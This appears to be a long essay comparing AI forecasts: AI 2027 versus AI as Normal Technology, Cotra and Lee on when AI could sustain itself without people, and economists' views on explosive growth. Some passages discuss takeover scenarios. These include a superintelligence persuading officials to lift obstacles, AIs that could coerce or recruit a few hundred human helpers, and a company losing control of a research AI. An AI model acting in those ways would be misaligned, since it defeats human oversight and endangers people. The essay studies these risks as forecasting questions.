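Suppose a sceptic gives that a 1 percent chance, compared with Kokotajlo's 20 percent. The likelihood ratio will be 20 in Kokotajlo's favour if AGI arrives by then, but only about 1.2 in the sceptic's favour if it doesn't. If 20 percent is the right probability, Kokotajlo's expected lead in log score is 0.43, compared with the 0.09 that separated the concerned group from the sceptics on American economic growth in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. The workshop might have found a near-term disagreement if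 the participants had asked for percentages, but they were looking for disagreements that both sides held strongly, and giving something a 20 percent chance isn't a strong belief that it will happen.

"Possible" is an even weaker claim. Everyone who called it possible for AI to saturate the tests by 2028, meaning to reach the top of the scale on all of them, will still have been right if it doesn't.

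### Why different theories give the same forecasts

Loose wording explains only some of the agreement. AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology also rely on theories of AI progress that predict nearly the same things until AI does most AI research.

A simple calculation shows why. If AI does a share *f* of the steps in AI research instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as before.

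| Share of the steps that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Two people could both expect AI to do 20 percent of the steps in AI research in 2026 and 50 percent in 2028, but disagree about what happens next. One might expect 99 percent by 2031, while the other thinks AI will stop at 75 percent because the remaining steps involve waiting for large experiments or learning from real users. If automated steps take almost no time, their forecasts of research speed would be identical through 2028 but differ by a factor of 25 in 2031. Automating half the steps only doubles the speed, which is why AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology can both say that AI research will accelerate, but not dramatically, before strong AGI.

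One reader of the joint essay asked whether AI would be normal technology in an intermediate case, where it did 60 to 70 percent of the tasks in AI research but people still had to supply the new ideas. By this calculation, research would go about three times as fast. That would be a large change for the laboratories, but research would not keep speeding up by itself.

The AI Futures Project's own forecasting method also shows how forecasts can be close at first and far apart later. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates "coding uplift", or how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026, and he thinks that the part above 1 doubles every five months. Uplift would then reach 3 after five months, 5 after ten and 17 after twenty. If it instead kept rising by half a point every five months, as it had just done by Kokotajlo's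 figures, it would reach 2.5, 3 and 4 at the same points. Nobody could tell 3 from 2.5 after five months, because the estimates of current uplift that Kokotajlo considered ranged from 1.04 to 4.

### Is AGI a property of the system alone?

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the joint definition of strong AGI, but they think any kind of AGI is a property of a system together with its environment. AI 2027 describes AGI as something a company could build in a laboratory and then release.

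Suppose two hospitals use the same AI. One has digital records and lets the AI order tests, while the other keeps paper files and doesn't let it order anything. The AI can do a junior doctor's job only in the digital hospital. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, someone could say the AI is closer to AGI there. On the other view, it has the same abilities in both hospitals, but the paper hospital doesn't make full use of them. If everyone agrees about what the AI does in each hospital and what it would do if the rules changed, this part of the dispute is about definitions.

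But Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that nobody will get strong AGI just by making language models larger in a laboratory, because AI will have to learn from the real world, which will limit how fast it can improve. The method of elimination can separate this prediction from the choice of words by using a sentence that doesn't mention AGI: "Before 2036, a laboratory will train an AI that can learn any office job as fast as the best new recruit, without years of practice in real offices." Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reject this sentence, while AI 2027 considers something like it more likely than not. Finding out who is right would also change what the two sides say about strong AGI, so their dispute is partly verbal and partly about what AI can learn without being deployed.

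### Can automated research get past the bottlenecks?

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to illustrate the limits on learning. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and data collection, but this took more than two decades because the cars had to be safe in each round before companies could put more of them on the road.

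*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that self-driving cars took so long because today's AI needs far more data than people do. AI Futures Project expects AI to help reduce the amount of data needed, and sees no reason why this improvement should stop at the human level. A reader objected that teenagers may learn quickly because their brains already have skills they can reuse for driving. If so, matching them might take more than a better way of learning from data.

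The two teams could settle some of their disagreement by tracking how much practice new AI systems need. If an AI learned to run a warehouse after ten days there, it would be hard to argue that real-world learning takes years.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. Suppose a new medical AI takes two years to develop and eight years to get through product design, training, regulation and changes in how hospitals work. If automated research cuts the two years to nothing, patients still wait eight years. In their view, AI can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design.

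The AI Futures Project answers that the most important adopters (AI companies, the government and the armed forces) won't wait. AI companies are good at using AI and face little regulation, so they can use a new model for AI research at once. If that leads to superintelligence, the superintelligence could help persuade officials to remove the other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor's eight years would then depend on how well hospitals and regulators resist a system more persuasive than any person.

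In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that recursive self-improvement is not a crux for them, though it is for Scott Alexander. But they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. So it would be at least somewhat useful for them to know whether it will be achieved, even if the answer wouldn't make them give up their view.

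### Disagreeing about the present

The teams also disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI now. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so their use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think the hours matter more than the number of users. They distinguish *deployment*, which gives people access to AI, from *diffusion*, which requires people to change how they work. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, less than 1 percent of users used one on any given day.

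The AI Futures Project objects that a technology can matter a great deal even if people spend little time using it. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, for example. An official who asked a chatbot to design a country's tariffs could change world trade in a single session.

Both teams can accept the survey's figures. They disagree about whether adoption is "fast" partly because they measure different things: how many people have tried AI, how long they use it, or how much they let it decide. But their predictions also differ. The AI Futures Project says use will rise quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

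### Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 against fifty years

In the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI is 2030, Larsen's is 2033 and Lifland's is 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor give no median, but they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next fifty years, which would put strong AGI in 2075 or later, at least forty years after Lifland's median.

Some of that gap might depend on what counts as a person outperforming AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, so better AI also makes people better. Suppose that in 2045 an accountant with an AI assistant makes fewer mistakes than AI alone, and AI alone makes fewer than any accountant without AI. Someone could describe this as people outperforming AI or as AI outperforming people. But if another AI could use the assistant as well as the accountant, the accountant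 would have no advantage under either description. AI 2027 expects that to happen and Narayanan and Kapoor don't, so most of the forty-year gap is probably a disagreement about predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform teams of trained people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections. They think such events, unlike chess, are too random for extra computation to help much. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters have kept getting better since the 1980s and that nothing suggests they have just reached the limit. It also admits that people may be closer to the limit in forecasting than in most skills, so a tie between AI and people would be only weak evidence against its general view.

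Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, give separate dates for the "automated coder" and for AGI, so readers need to check which milestone a date refers to. The automated coder is a lower bar than strong AGI because it only has to replace a company's software engineers. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His median for AGI in January 2026 was December 2030. Before the April update, Lifland's medians were 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AGI, so someone who confused the two could report that he had changed his forecast by three years when he hadn't changed it. His median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years, which is shorter than the three-year gap between his medians because both forecasts have long tails of late dates.

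In August 2026 the AI Futures Project again reported slightly earlier dates. It also said its forecasts would now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Only some of its forecasters had assumed this before. The new medians are therefore not predictions of when these systems will appear if regulation slows development.

### The shared predictions in 2026

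Results so far support the prediction about benchmarks. AI scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and well over 50 percent in September. Scores on other tests rose more slowly. By the end of 2025, AI had solved 81 percent of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 88 percent forecasters had expected.

High scores would not bring the two teams much closer to agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these benchmarks are poor measures of whether AI can do a job, while *AI 2027* treats a few of them as good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a related point about Lifland and the company Mechanize, that people can expect the same scores but a later AGI because they trust benchmarks less.

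The prediction about everyday tasks has three years left. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), AI agents were succeeding at research and coding but had disappointed as shopping assistants. Browsers that could act for people struggled to attract users, and Walmart's trial of selling goods through ChatGPT gave poor results. Low use is weak evidence of low reliability, since people may prefer to shop for themselves. In *AI #196* (November 2026), the commentator thezvi described purchases by AI agents as rising rapidly. In *AI #197*, a month later, thezvi judged OpenAI's newest model more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, the combination both teams had thought possible.

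The teams may eventually need to say what they meant by "reliably". They explained that a human travel agent might book an inconvenient flight to Paris but wouldn't send anyone to London by accident. Suppose an AI gets better seats and prices than a travel agent on 999 trips out of 1,000, but on the other trip it books London and claims to have booked Paris. The AI would do better than the agent on average, but its worst mistake would be more serious than the agent's, and the prediction sets no limit on how often such mistakes may happen.

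### Has AI independently discovered new science?

The shared prediction about science may already be wrong. In November 2026, thezvi reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Yudkowsky and Christiano had considered betting on in 2021. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. If the report is right, AI has helped produce one of the most important results in the history of mathematics more than two years before the date in the prediction.

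Whether this counts as "independently discovering new science" depends on what "independently", "new" and "science" mean. Some people don't call mathematics a science. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, so the result is a new proof of an old idea. A human mathematician shares the credit, so Claude may not have worked independently. A Lean check can show that the proof is correct, but not who came up with the ideas in it.

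The two teams could ask more specific questions instead. Who chose the problem and the method? How often did Alpöge help Claude when it got stuck? Could Claude solve another hard problem if a person only typed in the question? If the teams gave the same answers, their only remaining disagreement about the proof would be what to call it.

The proof also does little to show which team is right, because mathematics largely avoids the bottlenecks they disagree about. Mathematicians don't need laboratory animals, volunteers or a regulator's permission, and a computer can check their results. The original *AI as Normal Technology* essay says that hard limits apply when knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as with drugs and economic policy. A new drug that AI designed and tested in a tenth of the usual time would be much stronger evidence against the essay's view.

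### Marking AI 2027

In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared its own scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the paper moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

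They got the 65 percent figure by grouping 15 predictions into categories and averaging the categories. Averaging the predictions directly gave 75 percent, and the median prediction was at 84 percent. They preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they thought should count for less.

By August 2026 their estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. The rise may reflect faster progress, but they had also dropped some old predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025 that had turned out too high. The scenario's chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort. They call their forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen showed no change. The score for how much AI speeds up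 AI research was also very low. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, apparently from one of the graders, this was mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

None of this shows whether the evidence favours *AI 2027* over *AI as Normal Technology*, because comparing them requires probabilities from both sides, and Narayanan and Kapoor made no rival forecasts of computing power, benchmark scores or revenue. They say that disappointment with GPT-5 shouldn't have moved people towards their view, and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't move anyone away from it, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities grow quickly.

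The joint essay ends with a promise to keep working on metrics that would distinguish the two futures early. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that reports when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They say this capability is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so it would be useful to forecast the time between the warning and the effects. For example, if agents could do most bookkeeping in 2028, each team could predict when half of all firms would let them do it.

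### Is there a middle ground?

Many people have looked for a position between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works, because each view is a connected set of beliefs about how technology affects society, and someone who takes pieces from both may contradict themselves. They say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They also deny that their view is extreme, since few people outside Silicon Valley, in their opinion, would call someone sceptical for comparing AI to electricity.

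Yet some mixtures of the two views are consistent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a person can accept their argument about the economy but reject their argument about safety, which is that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. Such a person might expect hospitals and law firms to change slowly but worry that an AI company could lose control of a system it uses for its own research. Clara's view is also consistent and falls between the two. She expected AI to do all the intellectual work of scientists by 2028 but thought laboratories and factories would slow everything down.

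The AI 2027 team has pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but they refuse to predict much further ahead because they think detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's assumptions. They also think people's choices could lead to very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, so they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They want the limits on AI's power to come from outside the AI, through laws, institutions and human control.

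This makes the view harder to test. If a government gave an AI control of its power grid and disaster followed, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the government had ignored their advice. It would be fairer to both sides to make the forecast conditional and say that AI's effects will be gradual if organisations test it carefully and keep people in charge.

The AI Futures Project replies that organisations may not be so careful. It thinks the speed of adoption will depend on the most aggressive users of AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor took much of their evidence from hospitals, courts and insurers, which are among the most careful. In July 2025, for example, the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The AI Futures Project also hopes for the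 cautious world Narayanan and Kapoor describe, calls them about 75 percent allies, and agrees with many of their proposals, including whistleblower protections and rules that make AI companies disclose more.

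## What do the sides predict for the coming decades?

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree about the next two or three years, but their dates for strong AGI are at least forty years apart. Cotra thinks the deeper disagreement is about what happens after strong AGI arrives. In 2026 she proposed measuring takeoff speed by its effects on the outside world, above all by how fast physical technology improves.

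### Years of progress per year

Cotra's measure comes from the question that separated Ben and Clara. Once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, will physical technology make in each calendar year? She takes the old pace to be the average of the last twenty years.

In Planned Obsolescence, she attributes the fast and slow answers to different causes. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman through software alone, while physical technology hardly changes, and only then produces things such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light. On the slow view, AI improves itself at an accelerating rate only once machines also do the physical work of making chips, generating power and building robots, so physical technology starts to advance faster before AI can do all of science. She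 suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect hardly any change.

Cotra assumes that automated science arrives in mid-2028 under every view so that the curves can be compared. But she thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that people who expect a slower takeoff usually also expect it to start later.

She claims this one quantity underlies the disputes about whether the first country to build AGI could impose its will on everyone else, whether AI could drive humanity extinct, and whether anyone should slow AI down. To illustrate the first dispute with invented figures, suppose one country gets automated science six months before its rivals.

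| View | Years of progress per calendar year | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any change | 1.2 | 7 months |
| Slow | 20 | 10 years |
| Fast | 600 | 300 years |

A seven-month lead in weapons technology gives an army no great advantage over its enemy, but a lead of three centuries would probably let it do whatever it wanted. The case for slowing down also depends on how fast one expects technology to advance. Cotra would welcome a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before facing that of 2200, but someone who expects 1.2 years of progress per calendar year would see no need for time to adjust.

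The link between explosive growth and extinction is looser. An AI that could easily make both a plague and the machines needed to keep itself running could survive without people. But rapid progress also produces vaccines and defences, and we can't infer from the growth rate what the AI will try to do. The forecasters in the 2023 study of AI risk split almost evenly over whether explosive growth would make catastrophe more likely.

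The quantity is also hard to measure. If batteries have been getting 10 percent cheaper every year and then get 65 percent cheaper in one year, that is ten years of progress at the earlier rate. This calculation can't be done for the first nanomachine without guessing when people would have built it unaided. Still, the three views differ by a factor of hundreds, so even a very rough measurement would distinguish them.

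### When could AI do without people?

Cotra's second proposal is a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. The population includes AI systems and the chips, power stations, mines, factories and robots that sustain them. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after all humans died. They would have to repair and replace everything they run on. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build facilities to house them.

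The milestone depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. An AI that could run a power station through robots doesn't count if humans still run all the power stations. Cotra sees this as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and she thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years. She says anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. In Planned Obsolescence she wrote that such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She bet that many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast absolutely crazy.

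Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argued with her about it on Twitter, and the magazine Asterisk then brought them together. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), use the same definition and give these forecasts:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | No figure given |
| Within 20 years | No figure given | Less than 10% |
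| Median | Within 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure given | 10 to 20% |

Lee's chance for ten years can't be higher than his chance for twenty. If he gives 10 percent and Cotra gives 50, the expected gap in log score is 0.51, and if he gives 2 percent, it is 1.27. Both gaps are much larger than the 0.09 between the two groups in the 2023 study on American growth to 2030.

The forty years between their medians mostly reflect a disagreement about AI's physical abilities rather than its intelligence. Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within ten years, but he thinks it won't have the necessary bodies.

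### How many people would AI still need?

To find out what the disagreement was about, Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which AI still has the help of a thousand people. They would do unskilled physical work, wearing cameras on their heads and taking instructions from AI through earpieces. She asked whether he expected AI to manage with that much help many years before it could manage with none.

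Lee could imagine AI running a whole society with obedient humans doing the physical work a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra explained that she meant millions of robots, with a thousand or a few thousand humans handling whatever was left over. Lee still disagreed. He said somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and do the last 1 percent of the job that the machine at a particular mine in Chile can't do. These tasks are scattered over the whole world, so a few thousand people in one place couldn't do them.

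Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Lee gave about the same number for a future in which AI makes all the decisions. Cotra cares about the number because an AI that needed only a few hundred helpers could perhaps coerce or recruit them.

### Hands, repairs and know-how

At first, Lee and Cotra seemed to disagree about a fact. Lee said that humanoid robots weren't anywhere close to what was needed. Cotra took him to mean that they didn't exist, and pointed out that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them. Lee then explained what he thought was missing.

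A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful. Cotra's interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a hand feels. She also mentioned the reply that robots might use other sensors instead, as driverless cars use lidar.

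Robots also lack the durability of a human body, which works for decades and heals its own cuts. Lee describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. Six years earlier, he had visited Starship, whose delivery robots, little more than boxes on wheels, seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why.

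Whether Cotra's date is plausible depends heavily on how long robots last. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and double their output every year. By the end of 2036 they will have made about 20 million. If the robots last for decades, nearly all of them will still be at work, which is within the range of "millions of bodies" that Cotra thinks an AI civilisation would need. If each robot lasts only a week, about 200,000 will be at work, far too few for Cotra's date.

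Continued doubling would bring the total to 100 million in 2039 and a billion in 2042. Lee estimates that getting from a good prototype to that many robots would take ten to twenty years, so he and Cotra roughly agree about the speed of the scale-up. As Cotra noticed, they disagree about whether the scale-up has started, because Lee doesn't count today's robots as its beginning.

Robot prices would probably fall as production grew. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the history of solar panels, whose price fell by about 20 percent each time total production doubled. Reaching a billion robots a year would take about 16.6 doublings. At the same rate of decline, that would cut prices to about 2.5 percent of their current level, so a robot that costs $100,000 today would cost $2,500. Lee accepts that such declines are predictable once they have begun, but he objects that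 a cheap robot whose elbow wears out every week still isn't worth buying.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on these jobs before then, since chip factories can't keep up with demand, and that AI may also get much better at learning by trial and error. Lee isn't sure automating these jobs would be so profitable, because if the routine work in a chip factory is already automatic, replacing the remaining staff saves their salaries but may not produce many more chips.

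All this assumes that AI gets its bodies from robot factories. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might skip robots and instead direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades, much as engineers who can build airliners are nowhere near building a bird. The dispute again depends on how many years of progress AI would produce per calendar year. At 600 years per year, there would be no long wait for better robot parts either.

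### What would change their minds by 2029?

Collier asked both of them what they would expect to see within two or three years. Their answers overlap a good deal.

| Observation | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots become numerous, cheap and reliable, even with poor hands | Her date is on track | He was probably wrong |
| Robot hands and general-purpose robotics stagnate | Self-sufficiency through robots will come later than she thought | As he would expect |
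| Specialised machines take over more of the work of making chips and power, but few humanoids appear | Her date is still on track | People will remain essential |

Cotra and Lee disagree only about the last row. Cotra looks for machines doing more of the tasks that sustain AI, and puts little weight on whether those machines are specialised or general-purpose. Lee thinks firms that use specialised machines will still need people. A firm installs a robot, pays a person to bring it parts and repair it, and then expands by adding more of both. If machines do 99 percent of the work in an industry that has grown a hundredfold, the industry needs as many people as it did before. Lee's warning sign is a general-purpose robot that can replace any worker.

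Cotra admitted that he might be right about the last few tasks. She also suggested mapping everything that goes into producing and running AI and counting how many people could die today without affecting it. Nobody has made this count yet, but it would help with all three rows. If the number of people still needed falls from tens of millions towards thousands, the shape of the robots won't matter.

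Even a few years of poor progress in robotics would not fully resolve the disagreement, because Cotra finds it hard to give the route through tiny machines a very low probability.

### How fast is explosive growth?

Economists have a version of this argument about total output. In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, applied this definition to the United States in the same piece. Output per person there grew by about 2 percent a year in the twentieth century, so growth would have to reach 20 percent. Ten years at that rate would bring about ninety years of progress, which was once enough to get from covered wagons to rockets. That is roughly nine years of progress per calendar year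 on Cotra's scale.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, count growth as explosive only if the world economy grows by more than 30 percent a year. Besiroglu would call growth of 25 percent explosive and they would not, even if they agreed on every figure.

Besiroglu and Clancy used the same definition but disagreed about the odds of explosive growth. Assuming AI that can do most or all of the tasks people do, Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent, mostly at the low end of the range. Clancy ended by proposing that they meet again when output per person has tripled, which would take six years at 20 percent growth and fifty-five at 2 percent.

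Besiroglu's case rests on a standard theory in which output comes from capital, labour and ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a tool. Doubling capital and labour would therefore double output even without new ideas, and because more people are also looking for ideas that raise productivity, output more than doubles. For most of history, a larger economy fed more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop stalled in the twentieth century because the population can't grow by more than a few percent a year. The number of computers that do the work of people can grow as fast as investors will pay for them. Besiroglu says electricity never had this effect because it couldn't replace a whole worker.

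Clancy accepts the theory but doubts the conclusion. He describes a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which invention requires a huge number of different tasks, all of which must get done. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the others. But ideas get harder to find, so each remaining task needs 1 percent more hours. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent, which is roughly what happened in the twentieth century. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

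### One parameter behind the argument

How much partial automation is worth depends on whether plenty of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI does a share *f* of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and the workers it displaces spread themselves over the rest. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as many people. Under a common formula for combining tasks, labour as a whole becomes more productive by a factor of

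(1/(1 − *f*))^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ is a number below zero. The further it is below zero, the less one task can make up for another. At the extreme the exponent is 1, and the result is the same as for research speed in the discussion of AI 2027. Epoch AI's model of automation, GATE, uses −0.65 by default, which makes the exponent about 2.5.

| Share of tasks that AI does | No task can make up for another | ρ = −0.65 |
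|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 34 times |

These are upper limits, because reaching them would require factories and land to keep pace. If the increases in the last row took ten years, growth would be about 15 percent a year in the first case and 42 percent in the second. Over a century, it would be 1.4 and 3.6 percent a year. That is why Besiroglu told Clancy that his argument couldn't rest on bottlenecks alone. Clancy would also have to show that AI can't do something like a quarter of all tasks, and that automating the others will take about a century.

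Clancy answered first that machines had replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the clerks who did sums by hand without changing the rate of growth, even though firms could in principle have built any number of these machines. He also expects "a billion little bottlenecks", none of them decisive. Crops need time to grow, drugs need trials, and audiences want to see human musicians. The knowledge of how to do some jobs exists only in the heads of the people who do them. Lawyers and advertisers who use AI may mostly cancel out each other's efforts. The industries that AI does transform would become cheap and so make up less of the economy, and the slow ones would then determine how fast the economy grows.

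Besiroglu thought that AI could avoid many of these delays by running experiments in parallel, designing them better or simulating them. For example, a company could launch a hundred rockets at once and learn from all of them. He also argued that removing a bottleneck releases the growth it had held back. Clancy called much of this speculative, which is fair, but predicting obstacles to a technology that doesn't exist yet is speculative too. Besiroglu ended by saying that any probability between 25 and 75 percent strikes a balance.

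### What Epoch AI's model leaves out

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the optimistic case. Investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. With the default settings, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI does between 50 and 70 percent of them. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: developers who can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers who never find other jobs. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

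The simulation also gives world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It puts the ideal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, which they take as some evidence that the world is investing too little. That figure is at least as good a sign that investors can see something the model lacks, as they allow. Epoch AI says that GATE's results are not its own forecasts.

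The model assumes that AI can replace human labour in any task without a robot body, which is the point on which Cotra and Lee are forty years apart. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists this among its limitations and explains that there are no good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or what automating them would take. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines the opposite case, in which at least one physical task is essential to growth and impossible to automate. People then remain necessary however much computing power there is.

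GATE also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and including it would make the predicted growth faster. Potlogea and Ho conclude that both confident camps are probably wrong, and they find the confident sceptics harder to understand.

### What do economists expect?

Published forecasts of the growth that AI will add differ widely. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 1.5 percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, while a scenario by Korinek has output growing by 18 percent a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes these last two figures as 25-fold apart, but it compares a ten-year total with an annual rate. Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07 percent a year, which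 makes the gap about 250-fold.

Much of this spread comes from forecasting different things. Acemoglu estimates what AI will do in the near term to the tasks he thinks it can handle, while Korinek asks what would happen if it could do everything, so their numbers don't contradict each other. Cunningham has argued that most of the disagreement about growth is of this kind, and that people who agreed on how capable AI will become would largely agree on its economic effects.

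*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey of 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they forecast the American economy, first without conditions and then assuming that AI reaches a given level by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but firms needn't have adopted it.

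The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. The median forecasts of annual growth were:

| Group | 2045–2049, own expectations | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

So most economists wouldn't expect explosive growth even if they were sure that AI would progress rapidly. The median economist's 80 percent range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1 to 7 percent a year, which leaves at most a 10 percent chance of anything higher. Clancy, the sceptic in the earlier debate, is more open to explosive growth than the median economist. None of the median forecasts is close to the 19 percent a year that Christiano's four-year doubling requires.

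Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy explains more of the spread in long-run forecasts than disagreement about how soon it will exist. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The middle half of the economists gave the rapid scenario a 7 to 20 percent chance. If growth is one percentage point higher in that scenario than otherwise, raising its probability from 7 to 20 percent adds only 0.13 points to a person's overall forecast. But someone who expects 7 percent growth in the rapid scenario and someone who expects 1 percent will differ by 0.84 points overall, even if both give the scenario a 14 percent chance.

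This is good evidence of a substantive dispute, because everyone read the same description of the AI, but it isn't conclusive. The scenario describes AI that can do "most" tasks, and in the model Clancy described, growth stays ordinary when AI can do most tasks but explodes when it can do all of them. An economist who answered 3.5 percent might give a different answer for AI that can do everything. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than the group Karger and colleagues invited, though reweighting the answers changed little.

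The result is more striking because the scenario includes robots, so Lee's doubts about hands and elbows can't explain it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists the reasons economists gave. Electrification and computers took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and populations are ageing. Several economists also noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10 percent.

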